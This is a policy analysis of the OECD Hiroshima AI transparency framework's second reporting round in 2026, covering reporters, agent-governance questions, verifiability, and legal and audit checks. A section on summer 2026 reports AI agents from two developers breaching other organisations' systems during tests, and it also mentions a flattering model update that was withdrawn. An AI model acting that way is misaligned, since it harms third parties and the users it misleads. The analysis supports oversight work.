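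The best argument for a wider common language is that it would let readers trace responsibility along the value chain. If a hospital uses a chatbot that a software company built on a frontier developer's model, three organisations share responsibility for its mistakes. In the first round, suppliers such as Salesforce could describe only their own part, because their customers didn't report. If all three organisations fill in the same form, a reader can see where each assumes that another is in charge. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce makes the related argument that conflicting definitions of risk and transparency are a main obstacle to responsible adoption. Salesforce has an interest in this argument, since it contributed to version 2.0 and sells to many of these firms.

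A common form may also save work for companies that already follow EU rules. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a mapping by the French centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 relate to requirements in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of those, 58% align strongly or partially, which is a little under half of all the questions. A frontier developer that has signed the EU code could therefore publish much of the same evidence in a HAIP report.

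Companies that use the same form may still mean different things by the same words. At the launch, the magazine Alliancy found that speakers understood "trust" differently: as a condition for adoption at Cohere, customers' confidence at the online retailer Zalando, and collective resilience at Microsoft. Microsoft's representative, Hector de Rivoire, also warned that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than expected, and Alliancy concluded that the framework's challenge is now to keep up with the technology.

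The questionnaire also fits frontier developers poorly in places. Question 2.A begins with the decision to deploy, but some of the most important decisions come earlier, such as whether to keep developing a model that has reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A company can mention its rules for such cases under 1A, but there is no question about who decides whether to continue training. The category of "model developer" includes anyone who trains a model, from a start-up with a small speech model to OpenAI, so sorting the reports by role doesn't isolate the frontier developers. Readers can't sort by role on the website anyway, because the OECD lets them browse reports only by keyword, country or reporting period.

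Version 2.0's governance questions are more precise than version 1's for companies of every size, so the criticism that it suits frontier developers less well than version 1 isn't convincing. A more convincing criticism is that the OECD missed an opportunity. It can now direct questions to particular kinds of company, but the only question it recommends for model developers alone is about the sources of training data. It could have added a role for developers of the most capable models, with questions on who can stop a release and whom the safety testers report to, without giving small firms more work.

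## The second round of reports, June to November 2026

Organisations filed 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. Four more came out in November, from By My Side Labs in South Korea, SUHUL in the United States, Cognisant in Japan and Odysai in France. On 30 November the OECD listed 35 second-round reports, ten more than it received in 2025.

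| | First round, 2025 | Second round, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Without the French reports, each round would have 25 reports. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, which probably explains much of the French interest. Japanese organisations were the largest group in the first round, after Japan had started the Process. But Italy held the presidency while the OECD was designing the first questionnaire, and no Italian organisation has reported in either round. The United Kingdom is the only other G7 member with no reports.

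The new reporters include the Paris transport operator RATP, the legal research company Jus Mundi and the freelancer marketplace Malt. Cohere is the only well-known developer of general-purpose language models among them. The second-round reporters also include a preparatory school and several consultancies, although the OECD describes the group as organisations "developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems". Five of the 35 reports come from frontier developers, if Cohere counts as one, compared with five of 25 in 2025. The second round is therefore larger mainly because more companies that use or adapt AI took part.

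### Who came back

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations filed again, counting one American entry that has no company name in the text of the list. The entry is almost certainly Google's. The 2025 part of the list also has a nameless American entry, dated 18 April 2025, the date on Google's first report. The OECD's list of organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would come alphabetically. If the entry belongs to another company, 15 organisations filed again.

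Nine first-round organisations had not filed again by 30 November: ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. TELUS Digital's parent group, TELUS, did file again.

The OECD invites organisations to update their reports annually but does not oblige them to. By the end of November, the nine organisations that had not filed again had all gone more than a year without reporting. Of the 16 that did file again, 14 had also taken more than a year, since they first reported between February and April 2025 and filed again in June 2026 at the earliest. The other two, Hitachi and Infosys, had joined late in 2025 and filed again within twelve months. Companies had an obvious reason to wait for the revised form, which the OECD was working on in early 2026. Still, a gap of more than a year is long for readers who want to follow changes in a frontier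 developer's governance.

In 2026, pledges were a poor guide to who would report. The OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use the new form, not counting a gap where Google's name probably belongs. Only 20 of them had a report listed six months later, and the 35 without one included Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies that pledged at the launch had filed by late April, and Amazon followed in October. Those 13 were large companies, several of which had helped to shape the questionnaire. Many of the 2026 pledges came from smaller firms, which could more easily promise a report at a launch event than complete one.

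Pledging wasn't necessary for reporting either. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi reported without appearing on the pledge list, as did all four organisations that joined in November.

### Frontier developers on and off the list

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Second-round report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes, for the second quarter |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably, for the second quarter |
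| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the third quarter |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the third quarter |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes, for the third quarter |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Amazon and Mistral AI may simply be late. In 2025, Amazon filed more than six months after the deadline for first reports. Meta and xAI have neither pledged nor reported.

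Meta and Mistral AI are absent, as they were in 2025. The new question about who has authority to deploy a model would be especially useful for companies like these, which let people download their models, but neither has answered it in a HAIP report.

The last column gives the OECD's reporting period for each report, which seems to be the quarter in which the organisation filed it. Since the first reports under version 2.0 arrived in June, a second-quarter label points to a June filing. If so, Anthropic's report was at least three months old when the OECD published it, while OpenAI's and Microsoft's could have been only days old, so the three reports may not describe the same moment.

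Answering with links can cause a problem when the linked document changes. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026. If its June report links to that policy, as its 2025 report did, readers who follow the link after publication would reach a later version than the one in force when Anthropic filed.

### What the OECD found about AI agents

Two posts by OECD staff, dated 23 November and 1 December, analyse the 31 reports published in October. The first says that the reports "provide evidence of how organisations are translating AI governance commitments into practice". This claim is too strong, because the OECD did not verify the organisations' answers.

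The second post covers AI agents. The OECD found that 26 of the 31 organisations (84%) build or deploy them. Some run a handful of internal research agents, while others offer agentic features across thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

| Reported practice | Organisations, out of the 26 with agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
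| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| A description of how lifecycle risk management covers agents | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, including tools, data and connections | 8 | 31% |

The third row matters most for governance. A language model with access to a company's payment system carries very different risks from the same model when it only drafts text, and testing the model alone wouldn't show the difference. The eight organisations examine what an agent can access, using methods such as threat modelling (working out how an attacker or a fault could cause harm), reviews of the system's architecture and analysis of the workflows it supports.

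The design of the OECD's form may explain part of the fall from 20 to eight. Question 2 has a box for agent-specific risk identification, but the form has no box for assessing the whole system. The organisations in the third row presumably described this without being prompted, and some of the other 18 may do it but not have thought to mention it. Eight is therefore better read as a minimum, while 20 may be too high because ticking a box is easy.

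One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees. According to the OECD, it checks what other software each AI tool can connect to and what the tool could do if nobody intervened. After the first round, the OECD concluded that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. One firm doesn't overturn that conclusion, but it shows that a small company can describe its risk assessment precisely.

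Six of the 26 organisations report no specific practice for identifying the risks of the agents they build or use, and ten don't describe how their lifecycle risk management covers agents. These organisations may rely on general procedures for all their AI systems. That might be adequate for an internal research assistant, but is harder to defend for an agent that acts on customers' accounts.

### Approvals, limits and responsibility for agents

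Organisations with agents also had to state in question 14.A which controls they apply. The OECD puts approval for sensitive actions, escalation paths and ways to interrupt the agent into a single box for human oversight. A retailer that requires an employee to approve every refund its agent proposes could therefore tick the same box as one that lets its agent pay refunds but has an engineer who can switch it off if something goes wrong. The first retailer prevents a mistaken payment, whereas the second can only limit how many follow. Readers would need a written explanation to see this difference, but the only text field in 14.A for describing these controls is "Other".

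None of the boxes identifies who answers for an agent's actions. If the second retailer's agent pays out thousands of wrong refunds, responsibility could lie with the head of customer service, the engineer who set the agent's permissions, or the supplier of the model. Only question 21.A on the form could settle this, but it covers final accountability for AI risk decisions in general, and companies can answer it fully without mentioning agents. Logs would help an investigator reconstruct the payments, but they wouldn't show who had agreed to let the agent make them.

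The OECD covers agents in several other places. In question 1A, for example, companies may describe governance mechanisms specific to agents when they explain their thresholds for unreasonable risk, and question 13 has a box for revoking an agent's delegated authority. A careful company could give a complete account of its agents this way, but a reader would have to collect it from at least four answers. The same difficulty made governance hard to compare in 2025.

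OpenAI had already described this kind of control in its first report, in 2025, where it wrote that it evaluates advanced agents in real time through monitoring pipelines that "track and enforce safe behavior". If OpenAI ticked the monitoring box in 2026, the practice wouldn't be new, although a count of ticked boxes would have no 2025 figure for comparison.

### What the 2025 answers leave to compare

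The 2025 answers from the four frontier developers that filed twice are the baseline for any change in governance. The comparison here is between those answers and the 2026 questions, not the companies' 2026 answers, so it cannot show whether a company has added or dropped an officer, a committee or a board role.

Anthropic had the most to gain from the new format because it had answered most questions in 2025 by referring readers elsewhere. A link can't replace a required tick-box, so in 2026 Anthropic had to select at least one body or role involved in AI risk governance. Its report should show whether it claims board oversight, which was unclear from its 2025 report. But the second half of the question, on who advises and who decides, takes free text, so Anthropic could still answer it with a link.

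OpenAI's 2025 report does not make clear who decides. In its answer on how testing informs action, OpenAI wrote that evaluations before release inform "deployment gating decisions", and that model developers, product teams and risk reviewers are among those who review the results. It described a separate group of senior leaders that makes recommendations to management. It also sorted risks into three classes. The worst class, unacceptable risks, requires "redesign, escalation, or avoidance", but these passages do not identify the more senior people to whom such risks are escalated.

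Model developers and product teams have good reason to read the test results because they have to fix the problems, but they also have an interest in a launch going ahead. A full answer to question 2.A of version 2.0 would explain how much weight their view carries, whose signature OpenAI needs, and whether the senior leaders can refuse to sign. Listing the same groups again without ranking them would show no progress.

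Readers can also compare OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports for consistency. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that the two companies share a Deployment Safety Board, but Microsoft didn't mention it in its governance answers. In version 2.0, the "Other" box in question 21 gives a "distributed / multi-institutional governance arrangement" as an example, so both companies have reason to describe the board if it still operates. If only one does so again, the new wording will have made little difference on this point.

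Microsoft's disclosures could lose more detail than any other company's. In 2025 it named Satya Nadella, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, reported 396 reviews of sensitive uses, and gave a completion rate for its compulsory ethics training. The OECD now asks for the "roles or bodies" with final accountability, a brief description of the deployment process, and training methods. Microsoft could answer all three questions in full without repeating any of those names or figures.

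According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft said it had contributed to the informal, OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0 of the form. It also argued that nobody can properly assess progress if every organisation measures differently. That argument would support standard figures on governance, such as how many launches a review committee delayed, but the form's governance questions include no field for them.

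Google's 2025 answers on testing and risk didn't identify who makes launch decisions or which "governance groups" receive test results. Questions 2.A and 21.A cover both. If the unnamed entry is Google's, it is therefore a fair test of whether more precise questions produce more precise answers.

Cohere has no 2025 report, so its answers can only be compared with those of its competitors. In one respect it is a better test case than the four returning companies, because it had to answer the new questions from scratch, while they could reuse text they wrote for the old form.

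### When a detailed answer becomes a tick

Some answers, most clearly those on outside testing, could become less informative in the second round even if a company's practices have improved. In 2025, OpenAI named four outside bodies that had tested its models and reported that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had worked on GPT-4o before launch. In version 2.0, the OECD offers a box for independent third-party red-teaming and a yes/no question on whether a national AI safety institute took part, but it doesn't ask which testers a company used, when they had access or what they found.

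Disclosures about standards have a similar problem. In 2025, a reader could tell that Microsoft held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for two products, that OpenAI was reviewing the standard and that Google had helped to write it. The governance part of version 2.0 has a single box for ISO/IEC standards, with 27001 (information security) and 42001 (AI management) as examples. A company certified to 42001 would tick the same box as one that follows only 27001. The follow-up question, 25.A, asks for a description of the standards used, but doesn't ask whether an outside body has certified the company.

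The earlier part on risk evaluation is better designed. In question 5, the OECD distinguishes between organisations that contribute to standards, use them, or do both. That distinction would have made Google's 2025 answer clearer.

A company can still add the missing names and dates in the optional comment fields at the end of each part. A fair comparison of the two rounds therefore has to record lost details as well as new ones. For example, if Microsoft ticked every box in question 21 but no longer named the leaders of its council, a count of governance practices would show an improvement, even though outsiders would know less about whom to hold responsible.

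### The next analysis

The OECD plans a full analytical report on the second round. It first encouraged organisations to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis, but now says the report will draw on submissions up to 15 January 2027. The extension could bring in many of the 35 organisations that pledged but had not filed by the end of November. Among frontier developers, it matters most for Amazon and Mistral AI. Amazon's 2025 report arrived too late for the OECD's analysis of the first round, which covered only reports filed by the end of May.

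The later date also widens the period the analysis will cover. An organisation that files in January will describe its governance about seven months later than one that filed in June, and will have had time to read the 31 reports published in October before writing its own.

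## Whether the answers can be checked

The OECD will base its analysis of the second round on what companies wrote about themselves, as it did for the first. To judge how far to trust the answers, a reader has only a short declaration by the company and a short disclaimer by the OECD.

In version 1, a company finished its report by ticking a box to confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, the information was "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". The OECD didn't ask who ticked the box. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its annual report, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The Hiroshima declaration isn't false if a policy manager copies an out-of-date paragraph into the form in good faith. Nor is it false if the company's safety committee stops meeting a week later, because the declaration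 covers only the day of submission.

According to the disclaimer, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of reports before publishing them in full under the filing organisation's name. That organisation is solely responsible for accuracy and confirms that it has the internal authorisations it needs. The OECD would therefore publish a false answer about a board committee alongside accurate ones, and none of its staff would be responsible for catching the error.

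Organisations that follow the OECD's advice to leave out sensitive information don't have to show where they have done so. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its Risk Reports, the public assessments of danger from its models that it promises to publish every three to six months. It commits to say whenever it has redacted something, and aims to give a brief reason.

The no-review policy has some merit. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary adoption of the code, which is a much smaller job than auditing companies. Confirming that Microsoft's Responsible AI Council meets every quarter would require seeing its minutes, which the OECD has no right to demand. A superficial review could also be worse than none if readers took it for approval.

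### Four kinds of governance claim

Some governance claims are easy to check without anyone's permission, and others are almost impossible. The examples below come from the 2025 reports.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charter or published policy | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation | Get the document and read it | Whether people act on it |
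| A named officer | Brad Smith and Kevin Scott lead Microsoft's council | Write to them, or compare with other company statements | How much authority they use |
| A committee's decisions | Senior leaders at OpenAI review launches | Very little without minutes or a witness | Whether the advice ever changed a launch |
| Independence in practice | Microsoft's AI Red Team is separate from product teams | Look for accounts by former staff, or court records | How reviewers behave when a launch date is close |

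Public records support Anthropic's claim about its legal form. Companies file their certificates of incorporation with the state, and Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's from Delaware and shared them online. Willison (2026) quotes the purpose clause. In 2021 it referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and the later versions, up to 2024, refer to AI "for the long term benefit of humanity". The later wording nearly matches the mission Anthropic gave the OECD. An outsider can therefore confirm the legal form and the stated purpose, but can't tell from the certificates how the directors weigh that purpose against revenue.

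A precise claim can still be hard to check. Microsoft reported 396 sensitive-use reviews in 2024, but readers have no way to verify the count. OpenAI's statement that METR and Apollo tested its models contains no figures but is much easier to check, because being named gives both organisations a reason to read it, and they can object in public if it is wrong. OpenAI also pointed readers to the system card for its o1 model, which reports the two organisations' findings.

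Independence is the hardest claim to test, even for officials with legal powers. When OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important was that directors must consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. This is a stronger basis for board oversight than anything in OpenAI's 2025 report, which only mentioned that a board committee oversees risk decisions. But a director who approves a risky launch can nearly always argue that it serves the mission, and an attorney general would need emails or testimony about the director's reasons to show otherwise.

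### Policies that changed behind the answers

In April 2025, Anthropic answered the main governance question mostly by referring readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.1. In an undated copy of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says the policy sets safeguards in proportion to risk and adds more when a model reaches certain capability thresholds.

Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be right,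 but a customer who relied on the 2025 answer would have relied on a commitment that no longer exists.

Nothing suggests that the 2025 answer was inaccurate when Anthropic filed it, and the declaration didn't oblige the company to correct it later. Anthropic filed a new report in the second quarter of 2026, within about four months of the change. The OECD didn't publish that report until 2 October, so for more than seven months the newest Anthropic report on its site predated the company's central safety policy.

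The policy's governance sections changed less. Anthropic describes its governance commitments in version 3 as similar to those in the earlier policy. The table compares version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, with the governance checklist, for which Anthropic's 2025 report gave only links.

| Fact to look for | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Accountable officer | A Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy |
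| Body that decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment and on the plans that depend on it |
| Board or committee role | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of decisions afterwards, and must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on comparison with other developers' risks |
| Power to halt, and escalation | The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions; staff can report breaches anonymously |
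| Independence of safety reviewers | Rules on conflicts of interest for outside reviewers; no reporting line given for the internal experts who draft the assessment |
| Internal audit or external assurance | Regular internal reviews, and an outside review of procedure about once a year |
| Revision of policies | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust; no fixed schedule |

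The Trust is a body outside the ordinary shareholder structure that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The table helps readers test an answer under version 2.0. If a company like Anthropic ticks "Board of Directors oversight", a reader can compare the tick with a published procedure. Under Anthropic's procedure, the directors ordinarily receive the decision after two executives have made it. That is a form of oversight, but many readers would expect the box to mean more. A company with no published procedure can tick the box with less risk of being questioned, because readers have no procedure to compare it with.

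OpenAI's report has a different problem with dates, because the OECD dates it 15 April 2025, the day OpenAI published a revision of its Preparedness Framework. That framework is the policy behind OpenAI's answer on risk thresholds. Under the original 2023 framework, OpenAI rated models on a four-level scorecard and could release only those whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. In the revision, it kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels and moved to separate written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

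OpenAI's answer to the OECD seems to combine its older and newer frameworks. It describes a scorecard of "post-mitigation risk", which belongs to the older framework, and a rule that models rated High need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, which is close to the wording of the newer one. OpenAI probably drafted the answer while it was still finishing the revision.

OpenAI's answer on thresholds also has a more serious gap. In the revised framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The answer gave the rule without this exception, so readers would have thought the commitment firmer than it was. An outsider can find the discrepancy in a few minutes by comparing the two documents, but there is no evidence that anyone at the OECD was expected to do so.

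A report's date can also be uncertain within the OECD's own records. The online copy of Anthropic's 2025 report is dated 15 April, while a PDF of the same report is dated 22 April. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy applied on both days, so the discrepancy doesn't matter in this case. It would have mattered for OpenAI, because a report from 22 April should describe the company's revised framework.

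### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. These events are directly relevant to the companies' answers about incidents and oversight only if the companies gave those answers afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Second quarter, probably June | Anthropic files its second Hiroshima report |
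| 16 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, discloses an attack of 11 to 13 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents had probably carried out the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches of three organisations during tests dating back to April |
| August | Anthropic publishes a risk report that discloses a lapse in its safeguards |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the July attack |
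| Third quarter, day unknown | OpenAI files its second Hiroshima report |
| 2 October | The OECD publishes both companies' reports |

The dates for the July attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. Anadolu Agency (2026) covered Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

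Anthropic filed its report at least a month before its July disclosure, so the report can't be faulted for leaving it out. Some of the tests took place before the filing, but that would matter only if Anthropic already knew by June what had happened in them. The filing date alone also doesn't show whether Anthropic knew by then about the lapse disclosed in August.

Whether OpenAI's report should have covered the attack depends on when the company filed it. If it filed in early July, readers could infer nothing from an omission. If it filed in late July or early August, it knew its agents were probably responsible but was still investigating, and its lawyers would have had a fair reason to wait. By September it had published a technical report, so a filing from then on that described its agent controls without mentioning the attack would be hard to defend. For 2026 reports, the OECD's list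 gives only the quarter and a publication date, which is the same for all 31 reports in the October batch. Adding the day of filing would be easy and would show which case applies.

In version 2.0, the OECD asks whether a company documents its response to incidents and how it uses the records, but not which incidents happened. A company could therefore answer question 23.A truthfully and completely by describing an excellent record-keeping system, without mentioning a major incident from the week before.

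Later events allow a limited test of the 2025 answers. OpenAI had told the OECD that it would post publicly about incidents "with broader impact" and disclose to regulators where the law required it. Its August report is consistent with the first promise, although Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. OpenAI also described monitoring agents in real time to track and enforce safe behaviour, but in July its finding came a week after the attack ended. This doesn't make the earlier answer false, since fifteen months had passed and OpenAI never specified whether the monitoring covered agents in internal tests. But it does show that a reader could have concluded little from the answer. Anthropic's 2025 answer on incident records was only a link, so the report itself contained no claim to test.

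The two companies also let others examine some of their accounts, to different degrees. METR (2026) published a brief independent investigation of the July attack on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Anthropic asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to check a draft section of its August risk report against internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model rated the section candid and largely faithful after a 24-minute review, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting one incident when the company could have published a less specific version.

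Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing criticism of its own report. But an AI model reviewing the company that built it is hardly an independent check, a limitation stated in the review. The redacted incident is still instructive because readers know it exists and can press Anthropic about it. If the company had left it out of its Hiroshima report, readers would have had no way to tell.

### Outside scorers

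Researchers and campaign groups already grade AI companies on their public commitments, and they could be natural readers of these reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. The incident reporting page in the Winter 2025 edition has "No information found" on serious incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

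Three of those companies had filed Hiroshima reports more than six months earlier, but the institute doesn't list the reports among its sources on the page. Reading them might not have changed the result. The institute was looking for a framework for reporting serious incidents, while OpenAI's answers describe internal handling through investigation logs and reviews after incidents. A promise to make legal disclosures "where required" would hardly qualify. Still, if even specialists who collect evidence on this subject don't cite the reports, public scrutiny is a weak check on the reports' accuracy.

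The institute got more specific information by sending companies its own survey. OpenAI replied that it could withdraw a model version worldwide, and that it had done so with a GPT-4o update it found overly flattering. Outsiders can check that this withdrawal happened because OpenAI announced it publicly. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that can't take part in the Hiroshima framework, reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one full emergency drill in the past year. Nobody outside the company can easily confirm these details, but they are specific enough that a false claim about a drill would be a clear lie, while a vague claim about "incident response processes" could hardly be false.

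Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models uses a scoring method that would suit the Hiroshima reports well. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores each item, names the document behind the score and quotes the relevant passage. For instance, it gives Anthropic a point for describing how the company acquires training data and quotes the Claude 4 system card as evidence. Scoring the governance answers this way, and recording the date of each linked document, would have quickly revealed the mismatch in OpenAI's answer on thresholds. However, this method can test only claims about published documents, so it could not check a committee's decisions.

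### What the law can compel

Governments have begun to require some of the information that organizations report voluntarily under the framework. Their rules differ in who receives the information and what happens if it is wrong.

| | Hiroshima reporting framework | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Providers of general-purpose AI models; the code is one way to comply | Large developers of frontier models |
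| Governance information | Who oversees, advises, decides and is accountable | Who oversees, manages and gives assurance on systemic risk | Internal governance practices, as part of a published framework |
| Who receives it | The public | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | The public |
| Who can act on a false claim | Nobody under the framework | The Commission | The state attorney general |

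Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding under the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter commit to assign clear responsibility for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code goes further than the OECD's questions in one respect, by making assurance a separate responsibility, with a report to the board or a similar independent body.

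Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, so if a provider told it that a committee reviews every launch, officials could ask for the minutes. It can also evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code requires much more detail about incidents than the Hiroshima framework, under which a company can answer the equivalent question with "yes" and a short description. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, a signatory must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the matter. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution and keep the records for at least five years. The report has to cover the root cause and the chain of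 events.

Outsiders see little of this, which is a weakness of the EU system. Providers send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and need to publish summaries only in some circumstances. Ségerie and Salter, writing for the OECD, regard the two systems as complementary because the Hiroshima framework is both voluntary and public. A Hiroshima report could make some of the EU evidence public, but readers can't tell whether a company gave the public and the AI Office the same account. The Commission could compare the two accounts, and a company that knows this has a good reason to keep its public answers accurate.

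California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and comes closest to a direct check on a Hiroshima answer. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their internal governance practices. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban doesn't seem limited to documents the law requires, so a false governance answer on the OECD's site could well fall under it. A vague answer would probably be safe, which gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague answers.

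The binding document may also differ from the linked one. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A Hiroshima answer that links only to the policy would therefore take readers to the voluntary text, not to the document containing the commitments that California can enforce.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Unlike the EU and Californian powers, these audits will happen on a schedule, before anyone suspects a problem. Auditors could test claims about governance committees, which are otherwise almost impossible to check, by comparing a company's policy with records of actual launches. Confirming only that the policy exists would add little to what any reader can do.

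### External assurance and its costs

External assurance would address the two kinds of claim that outsiders can't test. A reader will never see the minutes of OpenAI's launch review or know whether Microsoft's red team has been overruled. An independent party could examine both and report its findings without publishing the records. Companies with good governance would benefit too, because without such checks, a company whose board questions management looks the same on the OECD's site as one whose board receives an annual slide deck.

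Bogen and colleagues make a milder version of the argument. They think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risk thoroughly, and warn that readers may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise if they can't learn how companies implement what they describe. They want companies to disclose any independent audits, whereas Ema and colleagues would leave audits to mechanisms outside the framework.

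The companies' simplest objection is cost. Several had trouble finding staff time even for an unaudited report, and a four-person consultancy couldn't reasonably pay for an audit of its governance. This is a good argument against requiring audits of every company, but a much weaker one for frontier developers, which already pay for such checks. OpenAI has a yearly security audit, Microsoft has a certificate for two products, and Anthropic has committed to an outside review of its procedures about once a year. For them, the additional cost could be as small as that of publishing the reviewer's conclusion next to the answer it supports.

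Companies also worry about confidentiality, as some did in the 2024 pilot. This concern applies more to disclosure than to assurance, since financial auditors routinely read secret records and publish only an opinion. Anthropic's rules for outside review of its Risk Reports work similarly. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and must keep confidential details private, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. The design is promising, but Anthropic requires such a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. A review that the Trust requests may stay private. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

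That shortage of qualified reviewers makes it hard to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it is less of an obstacle for governance. Anthropic's yearly review will cover whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Such a check wouldn't answer a question about a model's capabilities, but it covers most of what readers need to know about governance: whether the committee met, whether the board received the report, and whether the person with authority to refuse was asked before the launch. An ordinary auditor with access to records could establish all of this.

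The strongest objection to requiring an audit is that fewer companies would take part. A company that leaves the framework loses only the logo, and Business at OECD supported the framework in 2025 as voluntary reporting at each organisation's discretion. If an audit became a condition of filing, some frontier developers would probably stop filing. Experience so far gives this worry only limited support. Even with no audit required, Amazon had not filed again by the end of November 2026, and Meta and xAI have never filed. Lenient rules clearly don't guarantee participation, but these cases don't show how many more companies would leave if the rules became stricter.

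An optional field would avoid most of the risk. Frontier developers could use it to state whether anyone outside the company had checked each governance answer and, if so, who, when and with what result. The OECD included assurance among the subjects of an event in New Delhi in February 2026, but the form in version 2.0, which it launched three months later, has no such field.

Even then, readers would have to ask who chose the reviewer. Anthropic's policy excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company, individuals with close personal ties to its staff, and reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. It also requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice. Few organisations that know enough about frontier AI to do the review are likely to be free of all such ties, so a published conclusion would be much more useful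 if the reviewer's sources of income were published with it.
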